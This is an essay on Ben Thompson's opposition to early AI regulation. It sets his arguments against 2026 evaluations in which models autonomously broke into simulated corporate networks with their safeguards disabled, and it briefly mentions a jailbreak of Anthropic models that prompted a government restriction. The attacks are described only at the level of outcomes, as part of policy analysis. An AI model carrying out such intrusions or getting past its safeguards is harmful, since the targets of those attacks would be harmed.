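Thompson's first charge depends on his factual claim that many of the harms the order listed, such as learning to build a bomb or conduct cyberattacks, were "already trivially accomplished" on the internet. Sinofsky agrees and wonders how anyone with such worries would have permitted an encyclopedia.

This was half right in 2023. Anyone could find instructions online, and criminals sold ready-made attack software. But a serious attack on a well-run network still took skilled people, and making a biological weapon took laboratory work as well as instructions. AI had not yet changed much. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model was no better than existing tools at exploiting software flaws or moving through networks. The order, however, was aimed at future models that could automate powerful attacks, and developers had built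 some by 2026.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on simulated company networks. According to the institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In December the institute reported on a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The newer model took a median of 15.4 hours, at a median cost of $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

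The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly cautions that the result does not show that anyone can use the public version to break into a real company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware. It solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for its predecessor, but none in the top tier. Even so, no website in 2023 offered a $168 agent that could get through a hardened network on its own.

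Evidence from real attacks supports Thompson more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. But the centre said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The harms are old, as Thompson said, but they used to be rarer because they took more time and skill to cause.

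Thompson's first rule for officials was not to assume they knew the future. That rule should have made him more careful about dismissing a future danger based on what was available on the internet in 2023.

### When is it too late to wait?

Sinofsky thought regulation was premature because there were "no in-market products, and that means no in-market problems". ChatGPT had been available for eleven months by then, though it had caused little of the harm that the order's security provisions addressed.

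Waiting has real value, because officials learn which harms occur and can aim at those. It costs whatever damage happens meanwhile. Suppose a harm has probability p and would cause a loss L, and an early rule would prevent a share q of the expected loss that a later rule could not. If the early rule costs c, including any inventions it prevents, it is worth having when

q × p × L > c

Thompson and Sinofsky believe c is large, and nobody can count the inventions that regulation prevented. People who fear catastrophe believe L is enormous. The calculation also depends on the type of rule. A report burdens a developer far less than a licence can, so a person can consistently favour early reporting and oppose early licensing. But q is small if nobody acts on the reports.

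The case for regulating before harm appears is stronger when the harm is irreversible. A company can often repair its network after a break-in, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread.

American drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. After a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people in 1937, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide because she found the safety evidence weak. She did not know then that it caused birth defects, which affected some 10,000 children, nearly all of them abroad. Kelsey prevented a harm she had not foreseen, so early regulation doesn't always require a correct forecast. But Congress created this system only after people had died, and it also keeps useful drugs from patients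 for years.

AI may leave regulators less time to react. The AI Security Institute measures models' cyber ability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025 the institute had put the doubling time at eight months, so even specialists had underestimated the pace. At the faster rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year. The Commerce Department's cloud rule had been a draft for about that long when Biden left office.

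Their tests still gave useful warning. A model completed the simulated attack in April. A senior British official predicted in September that AI would favour attackers, but nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software patches, as Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Officials who waited for the reported rise, which came in November, would have lost the seven months after the test.

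The institute also sees these abilities emerging as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A developer may therefore create them unintentionally. Thompson is right that nobody can list a model's uses in advance, which is also a reason to test it before release. Such tests need not take long. Constantin reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November and that OpenAI launched the model about a week later. The public results came out on 1 December, when customers already had it.

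## After-the-fact regulation, open models and Thompson's later positions

Thompson does not oppose all regulation. In his 2023 Stratechery essay, he grants "a role for oversight and regulation" after an invention and allows that large platforms need some "at least in theory". But he doesn't say in the essay whether officials should start once a product exists or once it has hurt somebody.

Thompson is also vague about the tools of after-the-fact regulation, meaning rules or liability that apply once a product is in use and its harms are known. Such regulation often works through lawsuits, yet he praises Section 230 for protecting internet companies from lawsuits and complains that Klobuchar's bill "invites them". He was more specific in *Manifestos and Monopolies* (2017), where he wanted the law to presume that a social network harms competition when it buys another one. That rule addresses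 a familiar business and a familiar kind of harm, which is probably close to what he means by editing.

### Permissionless innovation

Supporters of this approach often call it permissionless innovation, a phrase that Thompson's essay doesn't use. Adam Thierer, the R Street analyst, popularised it in a 2014 book of that name. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Society would deal with lesser problems as they appear, for example through the courts and consumer protection law. Thierer contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the inventor.

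In his essay, Thompson agrees with Thierer about the default and the timing, but Thierer makes an exception for serious harm and Thompson doesn't discuss one. The exception is also difficult to apply in practice, because somebody has to collect the evidence for a compelling case before the harm occurs. The red-team results that Biden demanded were this kind of evidence.

Thierer still opposed the order. Besides his fear of a thousand cuts, he thought Congress's inaction on AI would make it easier for agencies to build "a sort of back-door regulatory regime". He also worried that the United States would lose the policy culture that had attracted inventors and investors, and become more like Europe. So he cared about who makes the rules as well as when, as did Sinofsky. In the conclusion that Thompson fully endorses, Sinofsky tells people who fear AI to take their case to Congress and "use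 democracy to validate those concerns".

### Should rules cover uses or models?

Instead of a compute threshold, Andrew Ng and Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, wanted the government to regulate applications, such as medical software or self-driving cars, and leave the underlying models alone. Fan gave the example of a weapon that anyone could assemble from an object detector, a classifier that guesses ethnicity, and a gun mounted on a robot dog. The detector would have fewer than 100 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the minimum size in Biden's definition. A rule based on size would therefore miss this weapon while burdening larger models that are harmless.

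Mowshowitz replied that a sufficiently capable model can't be separated from its uses. Once a developer publishes the weights, people will do whatever the model makes possible, and a law against some of those uses will not stop them. Policing uses would also require more surveillance than monitoring training runs, since officials would have to watch the instructions people give to every capable model instead of a few large data centres. He added that most of the order outside section 4 did deal with particular applications.

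Both sides have a point, but about different users. Regulators can identify a hospital or a bank and revoke its licence, so rules on applications work well there, and they also cover badly designed small models. They work poorly against a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home. The developer of a closed model can at least watch for misuse and cut off the account, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model, which is why the dispute over whether to regulate uses or models soon becomes a dispute over openness.

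### Was Biden's order a threat to open models?

Thompson barely discusses open models in his 2023 essay. He mentions Meta's openly released models only as a bet on other people's inventions, and he doesn't accuse anyone of trying to suppress open models.

The accusation comes from Sinofsky, who writes in his newsletter, Hardcore Software, that the incumbents who contributed to the order through lobbyists want "to thwart open source". He also predicts a fight over free speech, recalling the T-shirts on which activists printed restricted encryption code. He doesn't name any lobbyist or any clause that a company inserted. The order only commissioned a study of open-weight models.

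Narayanan and Kapoor checked the order's text more systematically. They sorted the policies that could affect open AI into six categories and found provisions from every category except licensing, the one most hostile to openness. They also noted that the reporting threshold was well above the scale of any model an open project had trained. They liked the emphasis on strengthening defences against attack, which helps whether or not attackers use AI, but found the incentives for AI development weak. Their overall view was favourable, though they warned that much depended on how agencies carried out the order.

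The study turned out as they had hoped. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for the time being. It examined how much such models add to the risk from closed models and existing technology, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it. The advice is close to what Thompson asks of officials, since the agency admitted uncertainty and chose to wait. But it depends on the monitoring that he attacked in his essay.

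Incumbents do not all oppose open models either. Microsoft (2026) hosts an industry letter arguing that American leadership depends more on a strong, open ecosystem than on any one frontier model. OpenAI and Google were late to sign the industry's July letter supporting open-weight models, and Anthropic did not sign, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). Microsoft sells computing and software that can work with any company's model, so its position follows its interests, much as Meta's did in 2023.

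### From DeepSeek to Kimi

Thompson took a clear position on open models in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. The release came on the same day that Trump revoked Biden's order. Stratechery described R1 as similar to OpenAI's o1 "except that it is actually open".

A week later, Thompson returned to his 2023 argument in *DeepSeek FAQ* on Stratechery. He reprinted his passage about early AI winners spreading alarm in Washington and said he had mainly meant OpenAI. In 2019, OpenAI had initially withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous to publish. Six years later, anyone could download a far better model, and Thompson concluded that the attempt at control had failed. He asked how much innovation the world had lost because the leading models were closed. He said he understood the fear of catastrophe, but he thought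 nobody could stop AI and preferred many AI systems to a few under an unaccountable board.

DeepSeek is good evidence that an American company can't keep a capability to itself for long, but it is weaker evidence about regulation. Washington had limited China's access to chips but had never restricted open-weight models, so R1 didn't get around any such restriction. A capability isn't safe just because it will spread, and its spread leaves defenders less time.

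He went further in July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American ones. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson (2026) points out that open-weight models are not free, because a company that downloads one avoids the cost of developing it but still pays to run it. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), against $30 for OpenAI's Sol. At those prices, Kimi's output costs more than Sol's if it needs more than twice as many tokens for the same job, and it reportedly needs significantly more. Thompson therefore expected the American laboratories to be fine.

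Thompson worried more about American open-weight developers. The large laboratories' terms of service forbid distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Chinese companies ignore the ban while American ones obey it, so the Americans end up distilling Chinese models that were themselves distilled from American ones. "I believe that open weight models are good for innovation," Thompson writes. He wants Congress to declare that collecting training data is fair use under copyright law, and to bar terms that forbid distillation, at least for American companies (quoted in Gruber, 2026).

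Thompson is known for resisting new laws, but here he proposes one. Like Section 230, it would protect people who build things from legal claims. It would also hurt the incumbents he accused of regulatory capture in 2023, so it fits his older argument well. The economics are less certain. In June Thompson had written that Anthropic and OpenAI had together lost tens of billions of dollars on models that open competitors, mostly Chinese, then distilled and turned into commodities. He thought this was a legitimate argument against the laboratories' business. Legal distillation would make that problem worse, and could leave less money for the frontier models that everyone else copies.

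The July article also deals with security. According to the excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Words of wisdom on Chinese AI and our responses* (2026), Thompson thought China was giving models away because cheap AI makes its robots and other physical products more valuable. He also thought the restrictions on using Fable and Sol for cybersecurity had left American companies dependent on Chinese models for their defence. He urged the Trump administration to loosen those restrictions and stop heeding the laboratories' "histrionics". His argument is sound where attackers already have an equally good model. It's weaker where the closed American model is months ahead, because restricting it then denies attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere.

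### Anthropic and the government

Despite his dislike of regulation, Thompson did not side with Anthropic against the government in March 2026. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the government had turned against it. In "Anthropic and Alignment", which Gruber (2026) quotes, Thompson argues that some capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, limit what the United States can do, which is why it can bomb Iran but not North Korea. If AI reaches that level, he argues, a company that controls it and sets conditions for the military becomes a rival power. Had a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms, he writes, the country "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company".

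Thompson thought current models were obviously not that powerful, but if they were heading there, he saw only two outcomes. Anthropic could leave decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Readers disagreed about what this meant. Nilay Patel, editor of The Verge, called it "a full-throated case for fascism", while Gruber took it as a case against rule by corporations. Both treated it as advice, but Thompson presented it as a prediction, writing in June that he had explained why conflict between Anthropic and the government was inevitable. The text mostly supports him, since it describes what a state has reason to do. But it doesn't read as wholly neutral, because he also calls Anthropic's insistence on its conditions "fundamentally misaligned with reality".

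The next conflict came on 12 June, when the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for all customers. The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, apparently from Amazon, an Anthropic investor. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

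On 15 June Thompson declined to judge the dispute because so many facts were contested. Two days later he took a firmer position, that the administration is "very likely wrong about Fable, but that is ultimately Anthropic's responsibility", according to his newsletter's summary of that day's update. This is a different standard from 2023, when he treated officials' ignorance as a reason to keep them out. One possible justification is that Anthropic had announced two months earlier that a model of this class was too dangerous to release, so officials who overreacted were partly taking the company at its word. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that the restriction would "push scale for Chinese open-source models". Thompson criticised dependence on such models in July.

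### "I'd rather roll the dice"

Amodei's September proposal to slow frontier AI development drew Thompson's broadest statement on regulation. In his 14 September update, whose title mentions "AI Commissars", Thompson calls the plan unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI", according to the newsletter's summary. Reece (2026), who had doubts about the implications, quotes the ending, where Thompson says he finds a national regulatory regime on intelligence deeply off-putting and a global one worse. He would "rather roll the dice and bet on humans figuring it out", because he thinks living freely matters as well as surviving.

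A week later Thompson traced the fear of AI doom to a philosophy that gives people who may one day exist the same moral weight as people alive now. In his view, this makes any precaution look worthwhile and innovation impossible. He responded to the worst scenarios with New Hampshire's motto, "Live Free or Die".

In 2023 Thompson based his argument on how little anyone knows about the future. Here he also appeals to a value, so more evidence of danger would not necessarily change his mind. His position also goes beyond what he endorsed in Sinofsky, since Congress could create a national regime by an ordinary democratic vote. His criticism of the philosophy is fair against people whose case depends on distant generations, but many who fear AI don't need that argument, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the eight billion people now living. The motto is also weak here because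 a person may choose to risk death for freedom, but a developer who takes that risk imposes it on everybody else too.

Much of this is compatible with what Thompson wrote in March. He can predict that a government will crush a defiant company and still dislike government control. He can also accept that elected leaders outrank a company on military matters without wanting an agency to supervise AI for everyone. His support for open models is harder to reconcile, because a state that wouldn't let one company withhold a technology on the level of nuclear weapons would hardly let anyone publish it for download. He can hold both views only while models remain well below that level.

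He could answer that nobody knows whether they will reach it, and in September he did appeal to doubt about the future. But in June he had written that if Mythos wasn't powerful enough to justify drastic government action, "the next one will be, or the one after that". By his March reasoning, that confident forecast makes state control likely, whether or not he finds it off-putting.

### Birchler's challenge

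In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering a formal government review of new AI models. The blogger Matt Birchler responded in Birchtree's *The Trump admin suddenly wants to regulate AI models* by quoting two passages from Thompson's 2023 essay with Biden's name removed. He presented them as if Thompson had just written them to attack the Trump plan as arrogant and blind to AI's benefits. Birchler, who had been fairly neutral on such oversight in 2023, asked whether Thompson would object as loudly this time. He suspected that Thompson criticised Democrats openly but kept quiet about Republicans.

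The order that Trump signed on 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing, so Thompson had less to attack in it than in the reported plan. Thompson published ten AI posts from 21 May to 10 June, and none of their titles or summaries mentions the order. This is weak support for Birchler, because a title and a one-line summary leave out most of an update.

The Fable restriction is a better test, since it took a product off the market, which Biden's order gave no official the power to do. Mike Masnick of Techdirt used it to accuse venture capitalists of hypocrisy for warning that Biden would shut down powerful models and then cheering when Trump did. Thompson, however, judged within a week that the administration was probably wrong, and he criticised its cybersecurity policy in July. But he was gentler than in 2023, and each time he put much of the blame on the laboratories.

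Partisanship could explain the difference in tone, as could Thompson's long-standing suspicion of the laboratories, which he also blamed for Biden's order. He was also mild when Biden, a Democrat, issued broad limits on AI exports in January 2025. Stratechery summarised Thompson's view as "the motivation makes sense", though he worried about the precedent.
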